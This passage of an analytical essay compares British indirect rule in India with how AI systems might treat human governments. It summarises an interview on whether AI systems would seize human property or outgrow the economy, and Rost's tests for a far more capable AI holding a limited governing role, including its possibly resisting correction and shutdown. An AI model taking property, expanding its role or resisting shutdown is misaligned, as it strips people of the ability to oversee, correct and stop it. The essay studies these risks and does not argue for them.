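In the AXRP interview, Filan raised the objection by suggesting that AI systems could take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi answered that newer systems would eventually make each existing one obsolete, so none of them could safely accept such a rule. Filan thought engineers might keep upgrading old systems in ways that would not work on people, and Assadi replied that people might be upgradable too.

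The tiny Indian states are the best historical support for Assadi's argument, because a general rule protected them after they were no longer useful. His own American example is evidence against it. Assadi thought President Andrew Jackson acted against the country's interests by taking the Cherokees' land, because other tribes then had less reason to trust American promises. Jackson took it anyway, so a rule can fail even when it serves the stronger side's long-term interest.

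Filan worried that one such failure could set off others. He imagined that each AI system had a 0.5 per cent chance of trying to take human property. With a hundred systems acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. Assadi hoped the other systems would police any that tried.

Assadi conceded that his argument fails if one AI system, or one closely co-ordinated group, quickly outgrows the rest of the economy and can supply all its own needs. This depends partly on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If *r* is above 1, improvement can feed on itself and accelerate. Assadi thought that recent values of *r* were about as likely as not to exceed 1, but that a fixed supply of chips and a shortage of new data would probably slow the process. He put the chance of such runaway improvement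 at 5 to 10 per cent, but he called the underlying estimates extremely noisy, so this figure is closer to a guess than a measurement.

### How long the dependence could last

AI systems start in a very different position from the British in 1858. They run on machines that people build, power and repair, in buildings that need the consent of governments and often of neighbours. The law also treats them as property. If they stayed dependent on human law, labour and consent for decades, people would have time to set terms, and AI systems might become entangled in human institutions that were hard to leave.

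Assadi expected a long overlap because AI ability is so uneven. In January 2026 he wrote that the best systems solved competitive programming problems far better than almost any employee of a leading technology company, but could not yet fully replace a junior developer and struggled to book flights. According to Salib and Goldstein, the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April 2026 but judged it too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. They also wrote that people remained far better at most work with complicated physical objects, such as folding laundry, though they did not expect this advantage to last very long. Their sources on laundry robots dated from 2022 and early 2024.

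This supports the claim that AI systems have advanced unevenly, but it provides little evidence about how long they will need people. Specific failures can be fixed within months, and a system that cannot do every job might still control the important ones.

A power that depends on local rulers early on also may not protect them later. The East India Company at first needed Indian rulers' permission to trade, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's revenue. In 1858, the British tried the last emperor in his own palace.

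### Governing across a gap in ability

AI systems might keep human governments, under clear limits. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) examined an arrangement that, on paper, is rather like paramountcy. A single AI system, far more capable than any human institution, would hold a defined role such as checking treaty compliance. Human governments would keep every other power, could suspend or dissolve the system's role, and would have to reauthorise it periodically. Rost assumed that the system was at least trying to do its job.

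Rost set six tests for this arrangement:

| Test | Main difficulty | Rost's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens cannot follow the reasons for decisions | Needs new political theory |
| Freedom from domination | People cannot effectively contest a far more capable system | Needs new political theory |
| Limited scope | The system's success invites wider powers | Better institutions might help |
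| Resilience | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions might help |
| Accountability | Overseers cannot judge its performance | Depends partly on technical progress |
| Correction and shutdown | The system could resist | Depends on technical progress, though disputed |

Rost regarded the first four as structural failures that would persist in any version of the arrangement. The underlying problem was that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A central bank knows more than the legislature that oversees it, but legislators with good advisers can tell whether it has met its inflation target, question its officials and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work, but with a far more capable AI system they would all weaken together, because each depends on overseers being able to judge what the system has done.

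Rost's argument is conceptual and uses standards from democratic theory, so one could object that the choice of standards determined the result. Rost replied that the same tests gave mixed results for existing institutions, including central banks and the European Commission. The analysis also covers only one AI system, and Rost accepted that several systems checking one another might avoid some of the failures.

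The history of paramountcy supports Rost's concern that an AI system's limited role would grow through voluntary delegation, emergencies and unclear boundaries. British power grew in similar ways, through agreements over salt, the famine of 1899 and claims to jurisdiction along railway lines. The princes could understand what was happening to them, and ministers such as Madhava Rao could answer British officials in the officials' own legal terms, but the British still wore down the princes' autonomy. People who could not follow an AI system's reasoning would probably do worse.

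### Where the comparison breaks down

Much of the case for indirect rule rested on how few British there were in India. Britain could not have produced another ten thousand trained officers at short notice, whereas AI systems could add copies of themselves as fast as chips and power allowed. An AI-run order would therefore need human intermediaries less than the British needed the princes.

The British were also human, so a Viceroy could understand why a prince cared about a salute or an heir, even if he thought the prince ridiculous. The Viceroy himself served for a few years, then went home, often to defend his record to critics. AI systems might share few of these concerns, although developers train them on human writing and could try to give them human values.

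Parliament provided another check. Ministers in London saved Mysore when the government in Calcutta wanted to annex it, and the Viceroy had to expect questions in both Houses after the disaster in Manipur. These checks were erratic, and the princes had no vote, but somebody outside the Government of India could overrule it. An AI-run order would have an equivalent only if people kept the power to replace or stop it, and Rost thought radical differences in ability would do the most damage here.

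AI systems might also keep human governments because they value people, including people's wish to govern themselves. Rost noted that communities can reasonably prefer self-government even when a higher authority would get better results. A system with these values would not need people to be useful in the way the princes were, so the arguments about labour, revolt and trade would matter much less. However, keeping existing governments would not necessarily help everyone under them. British protection made a bad prince harder to remove, and an AI order that guaranteed every existing government could make bad governments harder to remove too.
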